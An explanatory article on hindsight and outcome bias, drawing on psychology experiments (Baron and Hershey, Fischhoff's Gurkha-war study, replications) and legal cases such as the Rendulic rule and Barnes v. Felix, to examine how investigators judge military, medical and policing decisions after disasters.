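# Hindsight bias in judging military and technological failures

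## How can a good decision end in disaster?

Hindsight bias is the tendency of people who know how an event turned out to overestimate how probable or foreseeable it was beforehand. Psychologists have studied it since the early 1970s, and it can affect anyone who reviews a past decision, such as a judge in a malpractice suit, a historian, or an engineer reading an accident report. It matters a great deal after military and technological disasters. When a warship shoots down an airliner, or a fleet loses its battleships to a surprise attack, investigators have to judge whether the people involved decided badly, and they already know the outcome, which those people did not know when they made their decisions.

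Much of the trouble comes from confusing the quality of a decision with the quality of its result. A bet with known odds shows the difference. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, described several such bets to 40 people. In one, a man who has won a prize can take either $200 for certain or an 80% chance of $300 and a 20% chance of nothing. The gamble pays 0.8 × $300 = $240 on average, so he has a good reason to take it, though a cautious man could sensibly choose the $200. He takes the gamble knowing only the odds, and a fair roulette wheel determines the result.

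The spin of a wheel cannot make a man's decision about a gamble wiser or more foolish if he posted his answer before the spin. Yet when 40 people rated such a decision on a scale from 30 (clearly correct) to −30 (inexcusable), they gave it an average of 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost. The same people rated both versions, which appeared at different points in a series of sixteen gambles.

Decision analysts regard the distinction between a good decision and a good result as elementary. Ward Edwards, one of the founders of their field, called a decision "a bet" whose merit depends on the stakes and the odds (quoted by Baron and Hershey). On this view, a good decision makes the best use of what the person could know at the time, while a good result is one that people are glad of afterwards.

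### Four combinations

A decision and its outcome can each be good or bad, so there are four possible combinations. *Winning Isn't the Only Thing* (2026), a column in the American Statistical Association's magazine, Amstat News, gives each combination a gambling term. The table uses two hospital cases that Baron and Hershey discuss. In one, a physician decides on a heart operation for a 55-year-old man in constant pain. The operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. In the other, a nurse carelessly leaves a patient's bed railing down.

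| | Good result | Bad result |
|---|---|---|
| **Good decision** | Deserved win: the physician goes ahead and the man recovers | Bad beat: the physician goes ahead and the man dies |
| **Bad decision** | Dumb luck: the railing is down and the patient sleeps safely | Just deserts: the railing is down and the patient falls out |

The names of the table's cells suit poker better than nursing, because a poker player risks his own money while a nurse's decision puts her patient at risk, but the table's structure applies to both. Poker players use the term "resulting" for judging a decision by its outcome, which the columns show. An analyst judges it by the quality of the decision itself, which the rows show. Amstat News singles out dumb luck, in which a bad decision turns out well, as the cell that does the most unnoticed damage, because the person is rewarded before anyone sees what was wrong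 with the decision, and then repeats it.

The important case for anyone investigating a disaster is the bad beat, a good decision with a bad outcome. Some are bound to occur when people make enough risky decisions. If a hospital performs the heart operation a hundred times, it should expect about eight deaths, even if every decision to operate was right. Over twenty operations, the chance of at least one death is 1 − 0.92²⁰, or about 81%. Similarly, if a navy makes thousands of sound decisions under uncertainty, some will end terribly, and those are the ones that get an inquiry. As Baron and Hershey remark, nobody usually sets up a commission to examine a policy that turned out well.

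### Two biases, one patient

People judge a decision *in foresight* when they do not know how it turned out, and *in hindsight* when they do. The distinction has little to do with when they judge it. Fischhoff (2003), in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of the 1975 paper that opened the field, points out that the past can be as hard to understand as the future for someone who does not know the ending. A reader today who does not know how an obscure colonial war of 1814 ended is judging it in foresight.

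Amstat News explains the contrast between foresight and hindsight with a precise example from statistics. Suppose a series of measurements suddenly jumps to a new level. A forecaster using only the data so far will keep predicting the old level for a while and then catch up. An analyst who fits a curve afterwards, using all the data, gets a line that passes smoothly through the jump as though it had been expected. It would be absurd to mark the forecaster down for missing what the curve captures, since the curve uses data he didn't have yet. Some professional poker players guard against the same mistake when they review difficult hands together. The player describes the situation but isn't allowed to reveal what he did or how the hand ended.

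Knowing how a decision turned out can produce two errors. Hindsight bias distorts people's estimates of how likely the outcome was, while *outcome bias* leads them to rate the same decision as worse when it happens to end badly. The two are easy to confuse because both make the decision-maker look worse after a disaster.

Suppose the heart patient died during surgery, and two reviewers are examining the decision to operate. To keep the calculation simple, they ignore his pain and count only years of life. He would live ten more years without the operation, or fifteen if he had it and survived. At an 8% risk of death, the operation gives him an average of 0.92 × 15 = 13.8 years, so it is the better choice, and it remains so until the risk reaches one in three.

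The first reviewer has the patient's notes but no figure for the risk. Because he knows that the man died, he concludes from the notes that the risk must have been obviously high, perhaps 40%. At that risk the operation offers only nine years, so he finds that the physician should have refused. He reasons correctly from his estimate, but hindsight bias has made the estimate too high. The second reviewer shows outcome bias. She accepts the 8% figure she is given and agrees that 13.8 years is more than ten, but she still rates the decision lower because the man died.

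A record of the odds, written down before the operation, would correct the first reviewer's error. The second reviewer already has such a record and still makes her error, so she needs a different remedy.

Baron and Hershey designed their experiments to isolate the second error. They gave people the probabilities and told them that the decision-maker had no other relevant information, so people could not infer from a patient's death what a physician had known. In the first experiment, 20 students rated the physician's decision to operate on a scale from 3 to −3. It scored 0.85 when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died. The experimenters asked the last eight students whether they ought to take outcomes into account. Seven said no, though all seven had done so. Twenty students is a small sample, but *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) repeated the experiment with 692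 people recruited online and found the effect again.

Not all psychologists separate outcome bias from hindsight bias. *Looking Backward and Forward on Hindsight Bias* (Bernstein, Aßfalg and colleagues, 2016) lists outcome bias among the many aliases of hindsight bias, because all of them involve a failure to set aside privileged information. They do share that failure, but for assigning blame it matters whether a critic has the odds wrong or has them right and disregards them. After a real accident it can be hard to tell which error a critic has made, since hardly anyone writes down the odds beforehand, and the two errors can add up.

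Bernstein and colleagues divide hindsight bias into three parts: people misremember their own forecasts ("I said it would happen"), feel that the event was inevitable, and feel that they could have foreseen it. The last two occur separately more often than one might think. A convinced determinist, for example, believes that every event had to happen, but can still say that nobody could have foreseen a particular one. An inquiry into blame needs to establish whether people could have foreseen the disaster, and showing that it was bound to occur does not establish this.

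### From "would have worked" to "should have done"

A *counterfactual* is a claim about what would have happened had something been different. People often make such claims after a bad result, and many are true. In one version of Baron and Hershey's gambles, the man takes the sure $200 and then learns what he would have won by spinning the wheel. Raters scored his decision at 15.1 when he would have won nothing and at 9.3 when he would have won $300. In the second case, the counterfactual "He would have been $100 richer had he gambled" is true, but it is no criticism of him, because he could not have known it when he chose.

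That a good decision can end badly is much less obvious with people than with roulette wheels. In *Hindsight*, the American psychologist Baruch Fischhoff (1974) showed this with a case from the newspapers, that of Carl Bowles, a convicted murderer serving a life sentence in the Oregon State Penitentiary. The state had a scheme of overnight passes to keep prisoners in touch with the outside world so that they could rejoin it more easily. Bowles had been a model prisoner. In the spring of 1974 he went out on a pass and did not come back, and he later kidnapped and probably murdered a couple. The blame fell on the warden, Hoyt Cupp. A local newspaper said that Bowles's record, "as we read it now", showed that he could not be trusted.

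Cupp's critics argue as people do after almost every disaster. They find an action that would have prevented it, in this case refusing the pass, and conclude that the person in charge should have taken that action. Bowles surely would not have absconded from his pass if he had stayed in his cell that night. But to conclude that Cupp should have kept him there, the critics also need to show that Cupp had sufficient reason to refuse this prisoner, based on what he could find out at the time.

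The newspaper's "now" obscures how the escape changed the way the evidence looked. Good behaviour in prison looks like evidence of reform before an escape and like cunning after it. Fischhoff notes that even after Bowles had fled, the governor spoke only of what would happen *if* he turned violent, so the danger was apparently still unclear to people who knew about the escape. Telling wardens to refuse passes to prisoners who are obviously going to run teaches them nothing new. Cupp could have prevented this escape and every other by refusing all passes, but that is a decision about whether the scheme is worth its risks, and he would have had to defend it even when nobody ran.

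Fischhoff acknowledges that Cupp and others like him may have blundered, and that information about Bowles's true nature may or may not have been available when the warden issued the pass. But he objects that investigators tend to begin by asking who erred and why. He argues that they should first ask whether there was an error at all, which depends on whether anyone on the scene could have known what was going on and acted better.

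### Where the study of hindsight came from

The question came from military history as much as from psychology. After the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, the US Navy removed Admiral Husband Kimmel from command of the Pacific Fleet and lowered his rank. A congressional investigation later filled 39 volumes with evidence, much of it damning. In 1962 the historian Roberta Wohlstetter argued in *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* that the warnings Kimmel had supposedly missed were buried among reports that pointed elsewhere. Such confusion is hard to recall even when the events are recent. Wohlstetter opened *Cuba and Pearl Harbor* (1965), her article on the missile crisis of October 1962, by writing that the atmosphere of the crisis already seemed almost as hard to recall as that of the weeks before the Japanese attack.

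Fischhoff argued that the lesson of Kimmel's case depends on what the admiral could have known. If he saw the attack coming, or could have, he was negligent or worse, and the remedy is to find better officers. If the danger is apparent only in retrospect, he deserved fairer treatment, or else conviction on the different charge of failing to be ready for every possible surprise. The navy would then need to spend more on preventing surprises or preparing for them, because dismissing the admiral would leave his successor just as exposed.

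The psychological strand began with *Why I Do Not Attend Case Conferences* (Meehl, 1973), in which Meehl, a clinician, listed the bad reasoning that had irritated him at meetings where psychiatrists and psychologists discuss a patient. One example was the "ad hoc fallacy", which arises because it is easy to "cook up plausible-sounding explanations" of why the patient is the way he is once the evidence is in. He thought the setting made this worse because nobody could be proved wrong. In the equivalent meeting in internal medicine, a physician has to commit himself to a diagnosis before a pathologist reports what the post-mortem found, but psychiatry had no such report.

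Fischhoff read Meehl's article as a graduate student at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. According to his curriculum vitae (Fischhoff, 2024), his advisers were Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who were then starting the research on errors of judgment that made them famous. He took Meehl to mean that clinicians have an exaggerated sense of having known all along how a case would turn out, and he suspected that the same was true in politics and war. In *Hindsight bias*, a later introduction to his papers on the subject, he writes that Meehl inspired his doctoral thesis and that Wohlstetter strongly influenced it.

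Fischhoff added a way to test the suspicion. A person who learns how a battle ended may have good reason to revise his view of the armies, so a change of mind is not in itself a bias. To separate such learning from the illusion of having known, Fischhoff told some readers of a short history how it ended, withheld the ending from others, and compared what the two groups thought had been foreseeable. His retrospective, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), reports that later studies have found the bias in a wide variety of experiments and real settings. But FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replication studies, lists one successful replication of the 1975 paper and two failures.

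## How does knowing the outcome change what seems to have been foreseeable?

For his 1975 paper, Fischhoff took a passage of about 150 words from a history book. It describes an obscure colonial war that began when the British governor-general of India decided to stop Gurkha raids from Nepal. A reader who doesn't know how the war ended can find support in the passage for almost any result. The Gurkhas had only some 12,000 men, but they fought bravely on ground that suited their raids. The older British commanders were used to enemies on the plains who ran from a determined attack, and in the mountains they had trouble even finding the enemy. Their troops suffered from heat and cold, and their officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses".

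### Four endings for one war

One group of students read only this passage. Four other groups read it with an added sentence stating the result, which was different for each group: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, a stalemate without a peace settlement or a stalemate with one. The British did win, so three of the four groups received a false ending. All five groups then estimated how probable each result had been given the passage, with the estimates adding up to 100%. The table gives the average estimates for each group of 20.

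| Result | Estimate by readers who had no ending | Estimate by readers who believed this ending |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate, no peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate, peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

The figures in the last column come from different groups and add up to about 171%. Whichever ending readers believed, the same dozen facts made it seem more likely to them.

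Fischhoff ran the experiment six times at two Israeli universities, using this passage and three others, which described a near-riot in Atlanta in 1967 and two patients in psychotherapy. All 24 endings seemed more probable to the readers who believed they had happened, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. The 23.4-point rise for the British victory was the largest, so it is not typical of the size of the effect.

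He also expressed the change in odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. The odds of the British victory rose from about 0.51 (0.338/0.662) to about 1.34 (0.572/0.428), a 2.6-fold increase. Across all 24 endings, learning the result roughly doubled its odds, with an average multiplier of 1.96. The multiplier tended to be higher for endings that had looked unlikely. One ending to the Atlanta story rose from 11.2% to 30.6%, multiplying its odds by 3.5. Disaster investigators have reason to worry about this pattern because they mostly deal with events that few people expected.

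Fischhoff called the effect "creeping determinism", but only 2.1% of the participants who learned an ending gave it a probability of 100%. The rest still thought that things could have gone differently. A reviewer may therefore sincerely deny that a disaster was bound to happen and still overestimate how likely it looked beforehand.

The ending also changed which facts seemed relevant. Fischhoff asked the students to rate each fact's relevance on a seven-point scale. In a Hebrew-speaking class, students who were given no ending rated the officers' "sharp reverses" 4.28 on average. The average was 5.78 among students who believed the British had won and 4.11 among those who believed the Gurkhas had won. Early defeats probably look like a valuable lesson if the army goes on to win, but seem less important if it loses anyway. The pattern was reversed for the remark that the campaign "was not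 glorious", which scored 5.89 after a Gurkha victory and 4.61 after a British one.

Other changes are harder to explain. Students who had no ending rated the small size of the Gurkha force 6.00, the highest score in the class, but those who believed the British had won rated it only 4.44, although it would help to explain a British victory. Single ratings are unreliable with about 16 students in each group, but the general pattern is firmer because the ratings depended on the ending to a statistically significant degree in all six runs. A reviewer therefore cannot correct for hindsight just by taking ten points off his final estimate, because by then he has already decided which facts are important and may have left the others out of his report.

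### Trying to ignore the ending

In a second experiment, Fischhoff gave 80 students the same passages with endings, but this time asked them to answer as they would have if they hadn't known the ending. The instruction made little difference. Students still rated the ending they knew as more likely than earlier students who hadn't been given one, in 13 of 16 cases and by an average of 9.2 points.

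The Gurkha passage hardly showed the effect this time. The estimated probability of a British victory rose only from 29.4% to 29.8%, and students who believed one of the other three endings gave it a lower probability in two cases. Fischhoff saw no reason for this except sampling error, which is plausible with 15 to 20 students in a group. The experiment was also weaker because Fischhoff took the foresight figures from his first experiment instead of randomly assigning some of the new students to a group without an ending.

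The third experiment did include such a group, and its task is closer to what an inquiry does. Fischhoff asked 94 students to guess how students at other universities, who did not know the outcome, had judged the same events. In 14 of 16 cases, students who knew an ending guessed a higher probability for it than students who did not, by an average of 8.7 points. Students who did not know an ending guessed that the others had given a British victory a 26.4% chance, while those who believed that the British had won guessed 39.4%. Students who knew an ending also expected the others to have seen the importance of facts that only the ending had made important.

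The guesses about other people closely resembled the answers people had given for themselves. Fischhoff inferred that his students worked out what others would think by imagining themselves in the same position. Investigators often do the same when they ask what a reasonable officer would have concluded. This works only if they can reconstruct what they would have thought without knowing the outcome, and the second experiment suggests that they can't.

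Hindsight bias also occurs in tasks as simple as recognising a shape. Wu, Shimojo and colleagues asked people to decide whether blurred photographs contained a person. Other people, who saw the photographs unblurred and so knew the answer, estimated how many of the first group had thought someone was there. Their estimates showed the same bias.

People misremember even forecasts they have written down. In early 1972, just before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people to estimate the chances of various events, such as a meeting between Nixon and Chairman Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, they asked the same people to recall their estimates. People remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually had to events they believed had happened, and lower ones to events they believed had not.

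### Three things that can change

The Nixon study measured something different from the experiments with the Gurkha passage. Roese and Vohs (2012), in a review also called *Hindsight Bias*, distinguish two designs. In a memory design, people make a forecast and later try to recall it, so researchers can compare the recollection with the original. In a hypothetical design, one group knows the outcome and another does not, and researchers ask those who know it to answer as if they did not. Only the memory design can show that someone has misremembered a forecast, because people in a hypothetical design never made one.

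The three parts of hindsight bias therefore need different measurements. Roese and Vohs also propose that they have different causes.

| Component | Typical thought | How researchers measure it | Main proposed causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted memory | "I said it would happen" | They compare a recalled forecast with the original | Failure to recall the forecast; new knowledge altering old |
| Inevitability | "It had to happen" | They ask whether any other outcome was possible | Finding a causal explanation |
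| Foreseeability | "I knew it would happen" | They ask whether the outcome was easy to predict | Ease of explaining; wish for order and self-esteem |

Roese and Vohs arrange the components of hindsight bias as levels, with memory at the bottom and foreseeability at the top. They expect that believing one could have foreseen an event makes it seem more inevitable, but not the other way round. They admit that there is little evidence for this arrangement.

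There is better evidence that the components of hindsight bias can change in opposite directions. *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes* compared people's ratings before and after they learned an outcome. Their memories of what they had expected shifted towards the outcome by 7.2 points, yet they rated it 12.6 points less foreseeable and 8.5 points less inevitable than before. A witness at an inquiry might likewise insist that nobody could have seen a disaster coming while misremembering how worried he had been about it. Measuring only one component could therefore mislead researchers about the others.

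### Why it happens

Fischhoff thought that people immediately combine the outcome with everything else they know and try to make sense of the whole. They do this so naturally that they don't notice it, which would explain why his students could not undo it. He also considered two alternatives. People may reason backwards from the outcome, which hides the points at which events could have gone differently, much as someone who solves a maze from the exit never sees the wrong turnings. Or they may start from a probability of 100%, because the event happened, and not lower it enough.

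Later work most supports the idea that people look for a coherent story. Roese and Vohs report that hindsight bias is stronger when an outcome has a straightforward causal explanation, and that it increases with the quality of the explanation. A surprising outcome can also increase the bias, but only if people find an explanation that removes the surprise. Because an official inquiry exists to find such an explanation, its members may come to see a disaster as more predictable as they work.

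Knowing the outcome can also change what people remember of the events before it. Roese and Vohs describe an experiment by Carli (1999), who gave people an account of a romantic encounter. Some read a version that ended in rape. A week later, they misremembered details of the encounter in ways that fitted this ending, while those who had read no such ending remembered it as more like an ordinary date. Knowing how an accident ended may similarly alter the details in witness statements that investigators hope to use to reconstruct it.

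Imagining a different result tends to weaken hindsight bias, because it reminds people that other results were possible. But a counterfactual that names a cause can strengthen the bias by supplying a satisfying explanation. Roese and Vohs give the example of an athlete who would have won if she had trained harder. "If the warden had refused the pass, Bowles would not have escaped" has the same form. On their account, Cupp's critics could make the escape seem more foreseeable to themselves just by repeating this true statement.

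People also pay attention to how easily an explanation comes to mind. In several experiments, researchers asked participants for either two ways an event could have turned out differently, which is easy, or ten, which is hard. Participants who struggled to find ten took the difficulty as a sign that no other outcome had been likely, and they showed more hindsight bias than those asked for only two. The effect disappeared when the experimenters encouraged them to blame the difficulty on something irrelevant, such as the lighting in the room.

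Motives may also affect these judgments. Many people dislike the idea that important events depend on chance, and they want to think well of themselves. Roese and Vohs suggest that the effect of self-esteem depends on whether a person was in control. Someone whose own decision went wrong can avoid blame by saying he could never have seen it coming, whereas a bystander can feel clever by saying he knew it would happen. After a military disaster, this would lead commanders to understate how foreseeable it was and the public to overstate it. However, the evidence on motives is mixed. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) pooled 122 studies and concluded that the main causes are probably cognitive rather than motivational.

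### A by-product of learning

Many psychologists have treated hindsight bias as simply an error, but a more recent account explains it as a side effect of a useful process, in which people who learn a fact adjust their knowledge of the whole subject. When they later try to recall an old estimate, they partly rebuild it from the adjusted knowledge.

*Knowledge updating in real-world estimation* (Gross, Kreis and colleagues, 2023) tested this account with the populations of countries. In the usual procedure, people estimate some populations, learn the true figures and then try to recall their estimates, which they remember as closer to the truth than they were. If people are learning about populations in general, they should also get better at estimating countries they have not yet seen, and their memory of an old estimate should shift even if they have learned only the populations of *other*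 countries. Gross and colleagues found both effects. The second is stronger evidence for the account, because people had not been told the true figures for the countries whose estimates they were trying to recall.

Many people know little about the populations of foreign countries, so the result might depend on unfamiliar material. Kreis, Hermann and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight bias through knowledge updating*, repeated the test on 300 people using the sugar content of foods, which is more familiar and varies over a much smaller range. The main results held. In an earlier poster with 292 participants, *Hindsight bias in the absence of outcome knowledge*, Kreis, Pachur and Groß (2021) found that relevant figures produced hindsight bias but irrelevant figures did not. This helps rule out the possibility that any number will shift people's memories towards it.

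These experiments are good evidence that updating is one cause of distorted memory, but weaker evidence about inevitability and foreseeability. People can learn something about other countries' populations from the true population of one, and they can check their next estimate against a known figure. A reviewer of a single war or shipwreck has no such check, and what he should learn from its outcome is a separate question from why his memory changes. Even useful learning can make him misremember what he used to think.

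### Does the effect hold up?

Researchers usually measure hindsight bias as *d*, the difference between the average answers of people who know the outcome and people who don't, divided by the typical spread of individual answers. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 252 results from 95 studies and found an average *d* of 0.39, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.36 to 0.42. If the answers follow a bell curve, then about 61% of the time a randomly chosen person who knows the outcome will give it a higher probability than a randomly chosen person who doesn't. Without bias, the figure would be 50%.

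Christensen-Szalanski and Willham had reached a similar result in 1991, a correlation of 0.17 (*d* of about 0.35), which they called small. Both teams found larger effects for "almanac" questions, which ask for facts such as the distance between two cities. Guilbault and colleagues found smaller effects for real events and case histories, which are closer to what an inquiry examines. Only 12 of their 95 studies were unpublished, and since journals have tended to favor positive results, the true average may be lower than 0.39.

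Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's 1975 work have had mixed results. Chen, Kwan and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, closely followed his second experiment, in which people try to ignore the outcome, and found an average *d* of 0.60 with 890 participants. They also repeated an experiment about the results of scientific studies from Slovic and Fischhoff (1977), *On the psychology of experimental surprises*, and found an average *d* of 0.40 with 608 participants.

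Seda, Fatori and Batistuzzo (2025) repeated this second experiment with 431 people in Brazil, after registering their plan. They found no significant difference between judgments in hindsight and in foresight. When they pooled all their comparisons, *d* was only 0.12, with a reported confidence interval of 0.07 to 0.37. That interval is oddly lopsided around 0.12, so one of these figures may be a misprint.

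The other failed replication listed by FORRT, Pinto (2024), may well describe the same data as the Brazilian team's. Both projects looked at symptoms of depression, and the sentences reporting their main results are almost identical. If so, the record consists of one large successful replication and one smaller failed one.

The Brazilian study's sample size limits what its failure can show. Fischhoff's design needs five groups, one told no ending and one for each of the four endings. If the researchers divided the 431 people evenly, each group had about 86. A comparison between two groups of that size has about a 98% chance of detecting an effect of 0.60, but about a 73% chance of detecting one of 0.39. The result is therefore strong evidence against an effect as large as Chen and colleagues found, at least in that sample, and weaker evidence against one of average size.

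The gap between 0.60 and 0.12 is probably too large to be sampling error, and nobody has yet explained it. Seda and colleagues note that their passages had neutral outcomes, which people might care about less. But Guilbault and colleagues found larger effects for neutral outcomes than for good or bad ones, so this is unlikely to be the reason. Differences in the participants or the translated passages could still explain the gap. Both teams used a hypothetical design, so neither result affects the evidence that people misremember their own forecasts.

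Fischhoff is more confident about the field in a 2025 retrospective. He writes that other disciplines have blamed the bias for practical problems in areas such as clinical diagnosis, patent evaluation and safety engineering, and that warning people about it has no discernible effect. However, he chose studies he especially likes, so the article shows the field's range but cannot establish how often the bias fails to appear.

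Hartmut Blank, who has studied hindsight bias for many years, has become more doubtful about how general it is. Rubin's *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias* describes a 2026 study in which Blank and his colleagues asked 351 researchers at conferences how expected their own results now seemed. Scientists often register their predictions in advance, partly to protect themselves from hindsight bias. If this works, those who had done so should have found their results less expected than the others did. Registration was practically unrelated to how expected the results seemed (a correlation of −0.01), and Blank and his colleagues concluded that the generality of the bias "has been overestimated". This evidence is indirect, because the same result would occur if both groups were biased and registration gave no protection.

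Expertise may not protect reviewers from hindsight bias. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham found less bias among people who were familiar with the task, but according to Roese and Vohs, the 2004 analysis of a larger set of effects found no relation between expertise and the bias once expertise was defined more strictly.

A modest bias does more harm when the decision was close. In the case of the heart patient, the operation was the better choice as long as the risk of death was below one in three. If hindsight adds ten percentage points to a reviewer's estimate of that risk, a reviewer who would have said 8% says 18% and still approves of the operation, but one who would have said 28% says 38% and condemns it. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham estimated that hindsight bias might change the decisions of anywhere from 0% of people to a maximum of 7% to 27%, depending on how familiar the task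 is and what people learn about the outcome.

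## Do courts and military investigators manage to ignore the outcome?

Courts had to deal with hindsight long before psychologists measured it. Their usual rule is to judge a decision by what the person could have known when he made it. American judges at Nuremberg stated the best-known military version of this rule in 1948, at the trial of Wilhelm List and other German generals. The United Nations War Crimes Commission's *The Hostages Trial* (1949) reprints the relevant parts of their judgment.

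### The Rendulic rule

One of the generals, Lothar Rendulic, commanded the German army that retreated from Finland into northern Norway in the autumn of 1944. Finland had made peace with the Soviet Union in September, and Soviet troops attacked the Germans as they withdrew. In October Germany recalled Rendulic's four best mountain divisions, about half his strength. He knew the Russians could follow him by land or put troops ashore behind him, but extreme cold and short days made air reconnaissance almost impossible, so he had little idea what they intended. His army removed most of the population of the province of Finnmark and then destroyed its houses, roads, bridges and ports to hinder a pursuit. The damage was still visible three years later.

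The Russians did not pursue him as far as he had expected. The judges accepted that, in retrospect, the evidence could well support a finding that the destruction was unnecessary. They convicted him on other charges but acquitted him on this one because they were "obliged to judge the situation as it appeared to the defendant at the time". They were satisfied that he had expected an attack, partly because his troops' gun emplacements and foxholes were still in the ground. Those positions are better evidence of his beliefs than anything he said at the trial, since his men dug them before anyone knew the Russians would not come.

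The judges cited little legal authority for their rule and left it unclear whether an honest mistake is enough. They asked whether Rendulic had acted "within the limits of honest judgment", but they also found that the conditions he faced were sufficient to support his conclusion, which is closer to a test of reasonableness. Lawyers still disagree about this, and *The Rendulic Rule and the Law of Aerial Warfare* describes similar disputes over mistakes of fact under the Statute of the International Criminal Court. A test of honesty is less exposed to hindsight bias, because the court only has to establish what the defendant believed, but it excuses foolish beliefs if they are sincere. A test of reasonableness does not excuse them, but it requires the court to estimate how the evidence should have looked at the time, and hindsight bias distorts such estimates.

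The same judges did not excuse commanders for ignorance they could have avoided. List had received reports that his forces were killing thousands of people in reprisals. Walter Kuntze, another defendant, claimed that he had never heard of action against Jews and Gypsies in his area, but reports sent to him described it. The tribunal held that a commander who fails to read his reports, or to ask for more when they are plainly inadequate, cannot use that failure in his defence. "The situation as it appeared to the defendant" therefore includes what he could have learned from his reports. Kuntze had such reports, whereas Rendulic had no reliable way of learning what the Russians intended.

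Later statements of the rule combine these two parts. When Canada ratified Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty containing the main modern rules on attacks, it declared that commanders must decide on the information *reasonably available* to them at the time, and that nobody may judge them by what came to light later. Australia, Italy, the Netherlands and Spain made similar declarations. The United States has not ratified the treaty, but its Defense Department, in the *Law of War Manual*, likewise expects commanders to decide in good faith on the information available to them at the time.

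### How far back should a court look?

Judges and investigators who ignore everything learned after a decision must still decide how much of what happened before it to consider. American courts have faced this question in cases about police use of force. In *Graham v. Connor* (1989), the Supreme Court held that courts must judge an officer from the perspective of a reasonable officer on the scene, without the "20/20 vision of hindsight". Some lower courts took this to mean that they should consider only the moment the officer fired.

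In 2016 Roberto Felix, an officer patrolling a highway outside Houston, stopped Ashtian Barnes over unpaid tolls. Barnes began to drive away, and Felix jumped onto the doorsill of the moving car. Two seconds later he fired the first of two shots, and Barnes died. The lower courts ruled in Felix's favour because they considered only those two seconds, when he could reasonably have feared for his life, and not his decision to jump onto the car. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that approach in *Barnes v. Felix* (2025).

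The justices held unanimously that a court must consider all the relevant circumstances, including earlier events known to the officer. Those events can help either side. In a previous case, the Court found that police were justified in shooting at a car that had almost stopped, because its driver had just led them on a five-minute chase that sometimes exceeded 100 miles per hour.

The period a judge considers can decide a case even if the judge ignores the outcome. Judge Higginbotham wrote the appeal court's ruling for Felix because precedent allowed him to consider only the last two seconds before the shooting. In a separate opinion, he said that he would have found the shooting unreasonable if he could have considered the whole encounter. The U.S. Supreme Court sent the case back without deciding whether an officer's own part in creating the danger counts against him. Military inquiries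 face the same difficulty when a commander has no good options left because of something he did an hour earlier.

Justice Kavanaugh, writing for himself and three colleagues, listed an officer's options when a driver pulls away: let him go, chase him, shoot at his tyres, or try to stop him by jumping on or reaching into the car. He argued that all of them are dangerous. Comparing the options in this way is useful for testing a counterfactual. Felix would not have shot Barnes from the doorsill if he had stayed on the roadside, but a critic who says he should have stayed there also has to consider the risk of letting a fleeing driver go.

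### Telling people to ignore the outcome

The rule that judges should ignore the outcome is easier to state than to follow. When Fischhoff's students estimated probabilities, they could not set aside an ending they had read. A court must also decide whether someone acted well, which is closer to the task Baron and Hershey gave their participants.

In the first of their experiments, described earlier, each of the 20 students rated successful and failed versions of the same medical decisions. The two versions of each decision appeared far apart in a list of 15 cases. This produced 140 pairs of ratings that should have been identical. The students gave the same rating in 46% of the pairs, rated the success higher in 44% and the failure higher in 9%. Many said they had remembered their earlier answers and repeated them, so the design probably understated the bias.

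When Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether outcomes should count, four added that they had not taken them into account. Yet all four had rated successes higher than failures on average, by between 0.29 and 1.43 points on a scale from 3 to −3. This sample is very small, but it suggests that a judge's sincere assurance that he ignored the outcome is weak evidence that he did.

The 2023 replication, *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, came closer to a court's situation because each of its 692 participants saw only one ending. They rated the physician's decision to operate at 1.81 on average if the patient lived and 0.45 if he died, a difference of *d* = 1.10. On the same bell-curve assumption as before, about 78% of the time a random participant who read that the patient lived would rate the decision higher than a random participant who read that he died. The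 effect was smaller when the patient himself had decided to have the operation (1.76 against 0.90, *d* = 0.77). These effects are large, but they come from a single story, and no group read it without an ending, so it is unclear whether success raised the ratings or death lowered them.

The two studies differ sharply on whether people think outcomes should be ignored. Seven of the eight students questioned in 1988 said they should. In the replication, only 44 of 705 people agreed (a figure from before the final exclusions), and even they were biased, rating the decision at 1.71 after a success and 0.96 after a death. The students had seen both versions of each case, which may have made it more obvious that the versions differed only by luck. Some of the online participants may also have taken "the outcome" to include the risks known beforehand. Even so, a judge who tells jurors to disregard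 a death may be asking for something difficult that many of them also consider wrong.

### Do experts do better?

Inquiries often rely on experts, who should at least know what a decision normally looks like before its outcome is known. American anaesthesiologists had good reason to check whether this knowledge protects experts from outcome bias, because the large study of malpractice claims they began in 1985 depended on colleagues to judge whether patients had received substandard care. *Mortality/Morbidity Committee Reviews International Safety Studies*, a report from the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation, describes how the investigators came to examine their own reviewers for bias.

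In *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) took 21 cases in which anaesthesia had injured a patient and wrote a second version of each, changing only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. They then asked 112 practising anaesthesiologists whether the care had been appropriate. The share of "appropriate" ratings fell by 31 percentage points when a temporary injury became permanent and rose by 28 points when a permanent injury became temporary.

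These reviewers were judging cases in their own specialty, as expert witnesses do in court, and still showed the effect. Caplan and colleagues did not test laypeople on the same cases, so they could not tell whether expertise had reduced it.

Soldiers also judge other soldiers by results. In *Either a medal or a corporal*, Israel Defense Forces officers evaluated a case in which a soldier either obeyed his orders or disobeyed them to do what the situation required. Each choice succeeded in one version and failed in another. Although the facts were otherwise the same, the officers considered the successful decisions more justified and thought better decision-making had produced them.

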